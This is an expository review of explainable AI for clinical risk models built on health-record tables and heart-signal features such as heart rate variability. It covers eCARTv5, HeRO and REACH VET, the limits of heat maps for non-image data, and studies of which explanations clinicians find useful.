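# Explaining clinical AI that works on health records and physiological signal features

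## The data, the models and the kinds of explanation

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely something is to happen to a patient, such as death within a day, sepsis or a return to hospital. Many use data that hospitals and practices already keep in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that holds a patient's measurements, diagnoses, orders, treatments and notes. A nurse could calculate the early models by hand by adding up points. Newer models often combine dozens or hundreds of variables in a calculation that nobody can follow by looking at it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to show how such a model used its inputs.

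Most XAI research has dealt with images and text. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) surveyed the work on tables and time series and found that these had received much less attention, although many health applications use them.

Prediction also differs from diagnosis. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) explains that a diagnostic model usually concerns a disease that is already present, while a risk model estimates the chance of a future event. Staff have to decide whether to act on a forecast when no test, such as a biopsy, can yet confirm it. Some hospitals have connected the alert directly to the emergency response. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues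 of a system that called the rapid response team automatically. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, but this association doesn't show how much of the difference the alert caused.

### Static record data

The simplest input is static record data, a table with one row per patient and one column per variable, in which the columns have no order in time. A feature is one input variable of a model, such as age or the latest blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear.

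The early warning score eCARTv5 works on a table of this kind. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes how it predicts death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its 97 features include vital signs, laboratory values, nursing assessments and the time of day. It is a gradient-boosted model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. During 2023 and 2024 it ran live on 205,946 admissions at 21 US hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it for use on ward patients.

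Such a table shows change over time only if someone has made a column for it. eCARTv5 has columns for trends and for the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours. When a new measurement is missing, the software carries the last one forward. However, values for blood gases and for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, expire after 24 hours. The developers chose this limit partly because doctors tend to order these tests only for patients who are already getting worse.

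### Signal features

A heart monitor produces far more numbers than a table can hold. Developers therefore often choose a formula that reduces a stretch of signal to one number, called a handcrafted signal feature, and give the model that number instead of the signal.

Heart rate variability, computed from an electrocardiogram (ECG), is the usual example of a physiological signal feature. It can be measured as the standard deviation of the intervals between normal heartbeats. For example, five intervals of 577, 597, 567, 587 and 557 milliseconds average 577 milliseconds, which corresponds to a heart rate of 104 beats per minute, and their standard deviation is about 14 milliseconds. A real recording has many more beats, but the calculation is the same. The standard deviation does not preserve the shape of any heartbeat or the order in which the beats came.

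The HeRO score, which neonatal units use to watch premature infants for sepsis, consists of features like this. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* (Sullivan and Fairchild, 2024) explains that premature infants with sepsis often show low heart rate variability interrupted by brief slowdowns of the heart. Because the slowdowns push the variability back up, the designers combined a measure of low variability with one of slowdowns (sample asymmetry) and one of irregularity (sample entropy). The score is the fold increase in the infant's risk of a sepsis diagnosis in the next 24 hours. *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* reports that the monitor at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam recalculates the score every hour on a scale from 0 to 7, and that a rise of more than 2 points above the infant's own baseline is a reason to consider blood tests.

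HeRO has better evidence behind it than most clinical prediction models. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that in a randomised trial of 3,003 very small premature infants at nine units, deaths from all causes fell from 10.2% to 8.1%. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, written by the trial's researchers, says that the only intervention was to display the changing risk, with no alarms or required actions, so the design did not depend on an explanation of the score.

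### Longitudinal records

A longitudinal record lists a patient's dated events in order, over days or years. Much of it consists of medical codes, which are standard labels for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, such as those of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD).

The US Veterans Health Administration has run a model on records of this kind every month since 2017. The programme, REACH VET, lists the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk of suicide, and Government Executive (2025) reported that it was still in monthly use in July 2025. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives all 61 of the model's variables, which show how a patient's history is converted into model inputs. "Depression diagnosis in prior 12 months" is one variable, and the same diagnosis in the prior 24 months is another. A depression code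 from fourteen months ago therefore counts as absent in the first and present in the second, regardless of the patient's mood since then. Other variables cover a diabetes diagnosis in the past year, emergency visits in the past month, and days of outpatient care in the single month 23 months back.

Other developers have handled dates more crudely. The electronic frailty index checks a record for 36 factors such as falls, osteoporosis and diabetes. It is available in every general practice in England, according to the British health research funder NIHR (2025). Nimmons, Clegg and Walters (2025), in *Using the new electronic frailty index (eFI2) to aid frailty identification*, criticise it for giving every factor equal weight and setting no time limit on problems that can resolve. Its replacement, eFI2, corrects both faults.

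Another approach gives the model the sequence of events instead of columns. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, treat a patient's history as a string of medical events, much as a language model treats text as a string of words. Epic, the largest US vendor of record software, has used this approach to build Curiosity, a model that generates likely continuations of a patient's history. It is not yet in routine use. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* that twenty organisations were validating it and that Epic planned to release it inside its record software in March 2027.

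### An invented patient

One hospital stay can produce all of these data. The patient in the table and the model applied to her are invented. The model predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, the same outcome that eCARTv5 predicts.

| Item | Invented patient | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 68, woman | Static record data |
| Reason for admission | Pneumonia | Static record data |
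| Medical history | Asthma | Static record data |
| Respiratory rate | 24 breaths per minute (high) | Static record data |
| Heart rate | 104 beats per minute (high) | Static record data |
| Oxygen | Receives extra oxygen | Static record data |
| Creatinine | 150 µmol/L (high) | Static record data |
| Urea | Raised | Static record data |
| Lactate | One test, ordered at night | Static record data |
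| Heart signal | ECG recording | Source of handcrafted signal features |
| Past diagnoses | Nine years of codes, several for diabetes | Longitudinal record |

### Risk scores and log-odds

A risk score is a number a model produces to express or rank a patient's risk, and it need not be a probability. A HeRO score of 2 means twice the usual risk. eCARTv5 scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentage chances of deterioration. When Churpek and colleagues tested the model on past admissions, patients died or were transferred to intensive care within 24 hours in 9.0% of cases with a score of 93 or higher, and in 14.2% of cases with a score of 97 or higher.

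Behind the displayed score there is often another scale, and many explanations use it. Logistic regression, the method behind both HeRO and REACH VET, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome. Gradient-boosted models usually add up the outputs of their trees on the same scale. If *p* is the probability of an event, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

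log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and log-odds of −2.20. If a feature adds 1.0 to the log-odds, they become −1.20, the odds become 0.302, and the risk becomes 0.302 / 1.302, or about 23%. Adding 1.0 always multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the change in risk depends on the patient's starting risk.

| Risk before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after adding 1.0 | Risk after |
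|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −3.60 | 2.7% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 73% |

The same "+1.0" in log-odds raises one patient's risk by less than 2 percentage points and another's by 23. A doctor who reads it as a fixed amount of extra risk will misjudge one of them. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the charts of one common explanation method can show either probability or log-odds, so the first thing to look for on such a chart is the unit.

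### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole population. For example, Churpek and colleagues rank eCARTv5's features by importance, with the highest respiratory rate of the past day, the oxygen supplied, the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past day and the heart rate at the top. A local explanation describes one prediction for one patient. A global ranking is a poor substitute for a local explanation because the invented patient's score might depend more on her urea than on her heart rate, and the ranking does not show whether a high value raises or lowers the risk.

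Explanations also differ in form. An attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led the model to a different output, such as the invented patient with a respiratory rate of 18, for whom the model gives no alert. A rule-based explanation is a set of conditions that are enough to produce the output whatever the other values are, such as a respiratory rate above 22 together with extra oxygen.

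A transparent model, one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, may need no separate explanation. (Mesinovic and colleagues use "transparency" more broadly, for the openness of the whole system around a model, including its purpose and testing.) The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a point score for ward patients, is transparent in this sense and is a serious baseline for other models. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters by how reliably each ranked cases that deteriorated above cases that did not, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 came first with 0.895 and NEWS second with 0.831.

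The boundary is blurry in practice. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* describes REACH VET as a logistic regression with established weights, so anyone who has the weights can recompute a veteran's score. But a person may not be able to follow 61 terms with overlapping time windows. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes its successor, REACH VET 2.0, as combining several models and 650 predictors that change over time, which will make it even harder to follow.

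When people cannot read a model directly, they usually rely on a post hoc explanation, which a second program computes after training. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies and found that the most popular choice for tabular records was SHAP applied to models made of many decision trees. SHAP is a software family that estimates an attribution called the Shapley value. Only a minority of the studies, across all data types, reported any validation involving clinicians, so a method's popularity is weak evidence that its explanations are good.

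The basic worry about post hoc explanations is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. LIME, another popular method, makes slightly altered copies of the patient, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Di Martino and Delmastro warn that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to that patient, the formula may not be faithful. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount of risk once the respiratory rate passes 22, and nothing more after that. A straight line fitted to copies of the invented patient with rates from 18 to 30 slopes upward, so it puts her risk higher at 28 breaths per minute than at 24, even though the model computes the same risk for both. A doctor would probably find the sloping line quite believable, so judging explanations by whether they make medical sense can miss this kind of error.

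Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, whose associations need not be causal. The Veterans Health Administration cautions, in a note that GAO reproduces, that REACH VET's variables were chosen to find the smallest combination that predicts well. The list may therefore omit diagnoses that predict suicide and include some that do not contribute to it.

### Who uses explanations

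Di Martino and Delmastro say that clinicians, developers and patients need explanations. Hospital safety committees and regulators need them too, and their purposes have little in common.

The doctor treating the invented patient has a few minutes to make one decision, and wants to know why this alert fired and whether it changes the plan. A developer looks for faults across thousands of predictions. If ordering a lactate test at night raises the score whatever the result, the developer wants to discover that before a doctor runs into it.

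A hospital safety committee has to judge whether the model works on its own wards. Churpek and colleagues found that the trend in respiratory rate was missing more often in one of their three validation health systems, probably because staff recorded the rate less often. Accuracy there was 0.807, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.872 in the best of the three. The gap may have other causes, but a committee that knows how heavily the model relies on respiratory rate can start by checking how often staff record it. A regulator judges the product before it reaches any particular ward, and needs evidence about its intended use as a whole. The FDA clearance of eCARTv5 was based on a study of how accurately the model predicts across hospitals and groups of patients.

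Patients may need explanations too. The Veterans Health Administration requires its clinicians to contact the people REACH VET lists and discuss why the clinic is contacting them. A table of 61 weights would be little help in that conversation. In England, patients can see new entries in their own records, and many dislike the word "frailty", which they associate with weakness and old age. Nimmons and colleagues advise clinicians who use the term to explain what it means for the person's health needs and goals.

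## Why image heat maps do not carry over to tables and signal features

The best-known form of explanation in medical AI is the heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. A doctor sees red over the lower part of one lung on a chest X-ray, recognises the cloudy patch there, and concludes that the model has responded to pneumonia. This approach does not carry over to the invented patient's laboratory values, because heat maps depend on properties of images that her record lacks. Heat maps are also less reliable than they look, even on images.

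### How a heat map is made

Grad-CAM, the usual method for medical images, was designed for convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for patterns. Near its output, such a network represents the image as many coarse maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much the score for a finding would rise if that pattern were slightly stronger. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the original image.

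An invented grid with four cells and two patterns is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Cell | Pattern A (weight 0.5) | Pattern B (weight −0.3) | Weighted sum | Shown on the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The viewer sees one hot cell, one warm cell and a blank left side, with no sign of the evidence against the finding. The four weighted sums average 0.3, and in many networks this average plus a constant is the score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in such networks the map only spreads the same score across the image. It shows where the evidence lies, but it is not an independent check on whether the finding is there.

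Occlusion is a simpler method. It covers one part of the image after another and records how far the prediction falls each time.

Both methods leave the interpretation to the viewer, and sometimes that works well. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise metal tokens in the X-rays. Both the tokens and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals. If a heat map highlights a metal token, anyone can see that something is wrong.

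### How well heat maps work on images

An explanation of what a model has learned should change when the model's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this layer by layer in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when none of the trained weights remained. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People find outlines of the right object convincing, which is probably why nobody had noticed the problem by looking at the maps.

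This test sets a low bar. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists who marked the same findings by hand. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. The classifier detected support devices very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, yet the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

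They could not tell whether the model or the heat map was to blame. A heat map has good localisation if it marks the diseased area, and it is faithful if it marks what the model relied on. If a classifier relies on a metal token in the image, a map that marks the token is faithful but has poor localisation. A map that marks the lung instead looks right but misleads readers about what the classifier used.

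In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show that heat maps can get better at locating a tumour without consistently becoming more faithful to the model. They trained a brain tumour classifier with the extra objective of keeping its heat maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. To test faithfulness, they removed or restored the highlighted parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed. One measure improved, one got worse and one did not change, so there was no consistent sign that the maps described the model any better.

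A heat map may not warn a hospital of a wrong answer, because the map for a false finding can look normal. Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false, depending on the site and the classifier. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and the maps for false findings were usually as concentrated there as those for true ones. This makes sense because a false alarm often comes from something in the chest that resembles disease.

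The classifier's confidence was a better guide than its heat maps to which findings were false. In Hanoi, 57% of one classifier's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting findings by heat map was slightly worse than keeping them all. Other properties of the maps might work better than concentration on the chest. The study also did not test how radiologists would use the maps, but Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a biased model.

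Surgeons have made a similar complaint. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, they rated explanations for software that recognises anatomy and gave saliency maps the lowest average score. One wrote that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident".

### The invented patient's row

Heat maps rely on four conditions: neighbouring pixels are related, all pixels share one scale, a region can be covered or blurred, and a trained viewer can interpret the result. The invented patient's row of record data meets none of them.

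Shuffling the columns of a health-record table loses no information, whereas shuffling the pixels of an X-ray makes it unreadable. Creatinine is next to urea in the table only because someone typed them in that order. Columns do depend on each other, but their positions don't matter. For example, a respiratory rate of 24 is more worrying in a patient who already receives extra oxygen. Di Martino and Delmastro cite such interactions, along with the mixture of continuous and categorical values, as reasons why several existing explanation methods do not suit tables.

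Because tables and signal features lack a common scale, a heat map can rank them differently depending on their units. The simplest heat maps colour each pixel by sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when that pixel changes by one unit. Suppose the invented model's log-odds rise by 0.08 for each extra breath per minute and by 0.01 for each extra µmol/L of creatinine. Respiratory rate is then eight times as "hot" as creatinine. However, many US laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL, and 1 mg/dL is about 88.4 µmol/L. In that unit the sensitivity is 0.88, so creatinine is eleven times as hot as respiratory rate, even though the patient and the model are the same.

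Multiplying each sensitivity by the feature's distance from a reference value gives a result that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. A rise from 16 to 24 breaths per minute adds 0.64 to the log-odds, and a rise in creatinine from 80 to 150 µmol/L adds 0.70. But these results depend on the choice of reference values, here 16 and 80.

Covering up a value is even harder because the replacement can also carry information. A creatinine of zero is impossible in a living patient, and a heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest. "No extra oxygen" is a real value, but it describes a healthier patient. Deleting her lactate result makes it look as if nobody ordered the test, which is also information. An average creatinine is possible, but combined with her raised urea it describes a different and more unusual patient.

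Even on images, the result of a removal test depends heavily on what replaces the removed part. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order of importance given by several explanation methods, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, which is smaller if confidence falls early. With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and random removal scored 0.355, so the explanations seemed almost worthless. When the researchers instead excluded the patches from the network's calculation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The black patches were darker than anything in a real scan, and probably disrupted the model's output wherever they were. Many tree-based models for tables accept blanks, but they have learned to associate a blank with patients for whom nobody ordered the test.

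The last condition is a trained eye that can interpret what the map highlights. A doctor learns little from a highlighted creatinine of 150 µmol/L, because she could already see that it was high. She needs to know whether it raised or lowered the score, by how much, and compared with what. A typical upper limit for women is around 90 µmol/L, but if this patient's creatinine has been near 145 for years, 150 is little change for her. The doctor may also want to know which values lowered the score, but Grad-CAM discards that evidence.

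Shortcuts are also harder to spot in a table. A metal token looks out of place on an X-ray, but every column in a patient's record has a medical name that sounds relevant. An explanation that highlights lactate looks sensible even if the model responds only to the fact that someone ordered the test at night.

### Signals and signal features

A raw ECG trace is closer to an image than to a table. Its neighbouring points are consecutive in time and share a scale, so software can colour a stretch of the trace, and a cardiologist may recognise a misshapen beat there. But *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that harmless background noise or a slight electrode movement can drastically shift the coloured area without changing the prediction. Di Martino and Delmastro add that for some signals, even experts may struggle to interpret the marked part.

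Once a formula has reduced the signal to a number, there is no single place on the trace to colour. The standard deviation of 14 milliseconds, for example, was computed from five heartbeat intervals and depends on all five. Setting it to zero does not remove it, because zero variability means a perfectly regular heartbeat. In the HeRO score for premature infants, low variability is a warning sign, so the zero would count as a dangerous value. Di Martino and Delmastro therefore class handcrafted signal features with static records, as tabular data.

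| Condition | Chest X-ray | Row of record data | Raw ECG trace | Heart rate variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours belong together | Yes | No, column order is arbitrary | Yes, in time | No, it is a single number |
| One shared scale | Yes, brightness | No | Yes, voltage | No, it stands beside features in other units |
| A part can be covered | Yes, but the filling affects the result | No value means "absent" | Partly, since a flat line has a meaning | No, zero means a perfectly regular heartbeat |
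| A trained eye supplies the meaning | Often | No, a number needs direction, size and reference range | Sometimes | No |

### Whether names make tables easier

Tables are arguably easier to explain than images, because every column has a name, while a pixel has no meaning of its own. An explanation can state, for example, that "a creatinine of 150 instead of 80 added 0.70 to the log-odds", so readers don't have to guess what a red patch means.

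Tomasson and Westerkull's master's thesis, *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026), offers some support for this. They predicted the survival of lymphoma patients from a table of clinical data and, separately, from medical images. The explanations for the table were more stable and easier to interpret, but different explanation methods highlighted inconsistent patterns, so clear column labels did not settle which columns mattered.

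Because feature names make an explanation easy to read, they also make some problems easy to miss. "Trend in respiratory rate" sounds like a measurement, but it is calculated from whatever the nurses recorded. A diabetes code may reflect what a hospital billed as well as what the patient has. Extra oxygen is a sign of illness, but it is also a treatment that someone decided to give. Creatinine and urea tend to rise together, so there may be several defensible ways to divide the credit between them. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumption that features are independent as a weakness of SHAP.

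### Which methods researchers use for which data

Researchers choose different methods for different data. Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. SHAP appeared in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11, and some studies used more than one. The imaging studies mostly used Grad-CAM and other heat maps, and the rest mostly used SHAP and LIME. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found much the same division in 62 studies. For sequences such as patient histories, researchers commonly used attention, the weights some neural networks use to combine the parts of their input.

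In reviews limited to images, the studies rely heavily on heat maps. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method and SHAP for 6. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies based on photographs of the mouth. Only 47 used an explanation method, and of these, 31 used Grad-CAM and 3 used SHAP.

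*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular health professionals, attributes the repeated use of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to their popularity rather than to systematic comparison. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* found the usual division of methods, with SHAP used for tables and Grad-CAM and attention used for images, but none of the studies it reviewed had measured how faithful the explanations were to the model.

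Researchers could have used imaging's tests of explanations even where the heat maps did not carry over. Adebayo and colleagues also retrained their networks on randomly shuffled labels to see whether the explanations changed, a test that works just as well on tables. A developer could shuffle the outcomes of past patients, retrain the invented model and compute the explanations again. If creatinine and respiratory rate still ranked highest for most patients, the explanations would not reflect anything the model had learned about who deteriorates.

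## What clinicians ask of an explanation

To learn whether explanations are useful to clinicians, researchers have interviewed doctors and nurses, shown them prototypes and asked them to rate different explanations of the same prediction. These studies are needed because retraining a model on shuffled outcomes can reveal that an explanation is unfaithful, but doesn't measure whether a faithful one is useful. The studies are small, and most record what clinicians say they prefer, which may differ from what improves their decisions.

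### The first interviews

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier study that had asked clinicians what they want from an explanation. For *What Clinicians Want*, they interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in training. Each interview included an imagined case in which the software contradicted the clinician. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them, and the emergency staff imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high risk.

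The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, both for this patient and across all patients, so that they could compare those variables with their own reasoning. They would accept a less accurate model if they knew where it fell short and why, for example because it had not used part of the patient's history. Intensive care clinicians also wanted to see what change in the patient had led to the prediction.

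The clinicians also regarded a certainty score as an explanation, a broader use of the word than is usual in XAI research. Some suggested that the software should report a result only when the model was very certain, because they already had too many alarms. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) turn the Toronto findings into a list of things developers can build. They distinguish two reasons for low certainty. The patient may be hard to predict from the available data, or the model may have learned from too few similar patients. They argue that in the second case it may be better for the software to give no prediction.

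Clinicians who had to act quickly did not want to look through similar past patients, a type of explanation popular with XAI researchers, although some were curious about how those patients had been treated. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals, another popular type, would also overload intensive care staff. These findings come from ten clinicians at one children's hospital, most of them already familiar with clinical machine learning, who were describing software they had never used.

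### How clinicians use the explanations they get

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies in which hospital staff had seen a real system or a prototype, and extracted 338 findings. Only four of the studies concerned a system in routine use, and the literature search ended in June 2024.

Staff used explanations mostly to check the output, a theme in nine of the studies. Dietitians who doubted a malnutrition score looked at the factors behind it. Doctors caring for kidney patients relied on their own assessment when they could not follow the reasons for a recommendation. This checking does not require much knowledge of the algorithm. One junior doctor wanted to know only "which factors and which values do I need to look at and why".

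In eight studies, staff also wanted explanations to identify something they could act on. "What you want are modifiable things," one participant said, noting that nobody can change a history of hypertension. Van Dort and colleagues warn that developers had not designed most of the models and explanations for this use. Changing a value that raised the score may not help the patient. For example, a sedative that slowed the invented patient's breathing would lower her score but put her in greater danger.

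Four studies reported that clinicians had trouble with SHAP plots or values. One participant complained of "too many dots in the plot", and another said "I am not a mathematician". A cardiologist also objected to a plain risk figure of 58.6% because the decimal suggested a precision for which there might be no evidence.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules compared

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of explanation on the same predictions. The 39 participants, from two US university health systems, were 21 nurses, 11 doctors in training, 6 senior doctors and one person who gave no role. The model was a neural network that processes measurements in sequence, trained on 284,302 admissions with 55 features. It predicted the same outcome as eCARTv5, which members of the research team had helped develop.

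The researchers made five synthetic cases by taking real patients from the top 5% of predicted risk and altering some of their measurements toward higher risk. Participants first looked at a table of the patient's values and ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise their ranking after each.

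The attribution showed five to seven features as charts over time, with bars for the importance of each measurement. The counterfactual showed three to five features, with a dotted line for the values that would have taken the patient out of the top 5%. The rule was a short text. In one example, its conditions were a lactate above 1.4, more oxygen than ordinary air contains, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. While these held, changing the other values was unlikely to take the patient out of the top 5%. The invented patient meets at least the last three conditions.

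Participants rated each explanation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings and the average number of features they ranked differently afterwards.

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
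| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure. Adjusted for the case, the order of presentation and the participants' characteristics, their leads on the three ratings were between 0.17 and 0.23 points. These leads were statistically significant but small, about 4% to 6% of the scale's range. When participants rated each kind of explanation once more at the end, the leads were no longer significant, but there were far fewer answers, so a real difference would have been harder to detect.

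The written comments were more lopsided. Fifteen of the 24 comments on attributions were positive, while 15 of the 23 on counterfactuals and 12 of the 25 on rules were negative. Most participants also wanted shorter explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred to see only the few most important features with their values, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule to a full one. Eighteen wanted to see several kinds of explanation together.

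Nurses and doctors differed in how much they valued explanations. Nurses rated the importance of explanations at 1.0 both before and after the cases, while doctors' ratings rose from 1.50 to 1.89. Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations have less effect on what nurses do because nurses more often follow set protocols, but they did not test this. They found no sign that a participant's role affected how much the explanations raised trust.

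Participants in the study judged their own trust and understanding, but nobody tested whether they could predict the model's output for another patient. All five patients were at high risk, and participants knew that the model had flagged them. The results therefore can't show which explanation best helps a nurse recognise a false alarm, even though clinicians mostly use explanations to check the model's output.

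The design may also have favoured attributions. The attribution display included every feature that appeared in the other two explanations, and it used charts where the rule used text. For the fourth measure, participants ranked features, and an attribution is already more or less a ranking of features. A change in a participant's ranking also does not necessarily mean that the ranking improved.

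### Where other comparisons differ

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, also found that attributions came first, but rules did much better here. Ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, reviewed records of COVID-19 patients and predictions of whether each needed a hospital bed. They rated SHAP, a Bayesian network (a transparent model that links variables by probabilities) and AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree around the patient and turns it into if-then rules.

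The five infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their answers, while the five emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. With five people in each group, one or two could account for much of this gap. Still, the answers suggest that the poor result for rules in the US study may be partly due to those particular rules, which tied each condition to a time such as "20.4 hours since admission".

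The Bayesian network came last, although the Toronto clinicians had asked for models whose reasoning resembles their own. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that its explanations were poor or that their training video had not prepared the doctors for it. Either way, a model that is transparent in principle may still be hard for a doctor to understand in half a minute.

Two doctors rated each set of ten cases, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods. The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half were wrong. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations made doctors agree so often, but it does show that doctors can like an explanation and still fail to notice that the prediction is wrong.

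In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 German cardiovascular professionals compared SHAP, counterfactual and rule-based explanations of one prediction about worsening heart failure, made from seven blood values. Twelve ranked SHAP first. Six mistook the counterfactuals, which were three alternative sets of blood values, for one patient's course over time. Others worried that colleagues would read the counterfactuals as treatment advice and, for example, order an unnecessary transfusion because a higher haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk. Ten found the rule, which used only two blood values, too simple to be of much use.

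These favourable results for SHAP seem to contradict the complaints that Van Dort and colleagues collected. The most likely reason is how the explanations were presented. The German participants saw a simple bar chart, and several did not know what its units meant until the interviewers told them. The Italian doctors had watched a training video. A hospital that installs the same software without a simple chart and some instruction would probably hear similar complaints.

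### Roles and settings

Clinicians also want information that no explanation of a single prediction contains. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know where the people in the training data came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out, so that they could compare their own patient with them. One gave the example of a model that does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30. The clinicians also found a single accuracy figure, on the scale from 0.5 to 1, hard to translate into practice, and some asked instead for measures such as false positives.

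Mingels (November 2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* and concluded that there is no universal list of needs, because what clinicians wanted to know depended on their role and setting. Clinicians generally cared more about how to act on an output within their existing work than about technical transparency, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also learned by trying systems out. They reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an uncertain or wrong output, which an on-screen explanation cannot provide. Because the reanalysis uses the same interviews, it does not independently confirm the first analysis.

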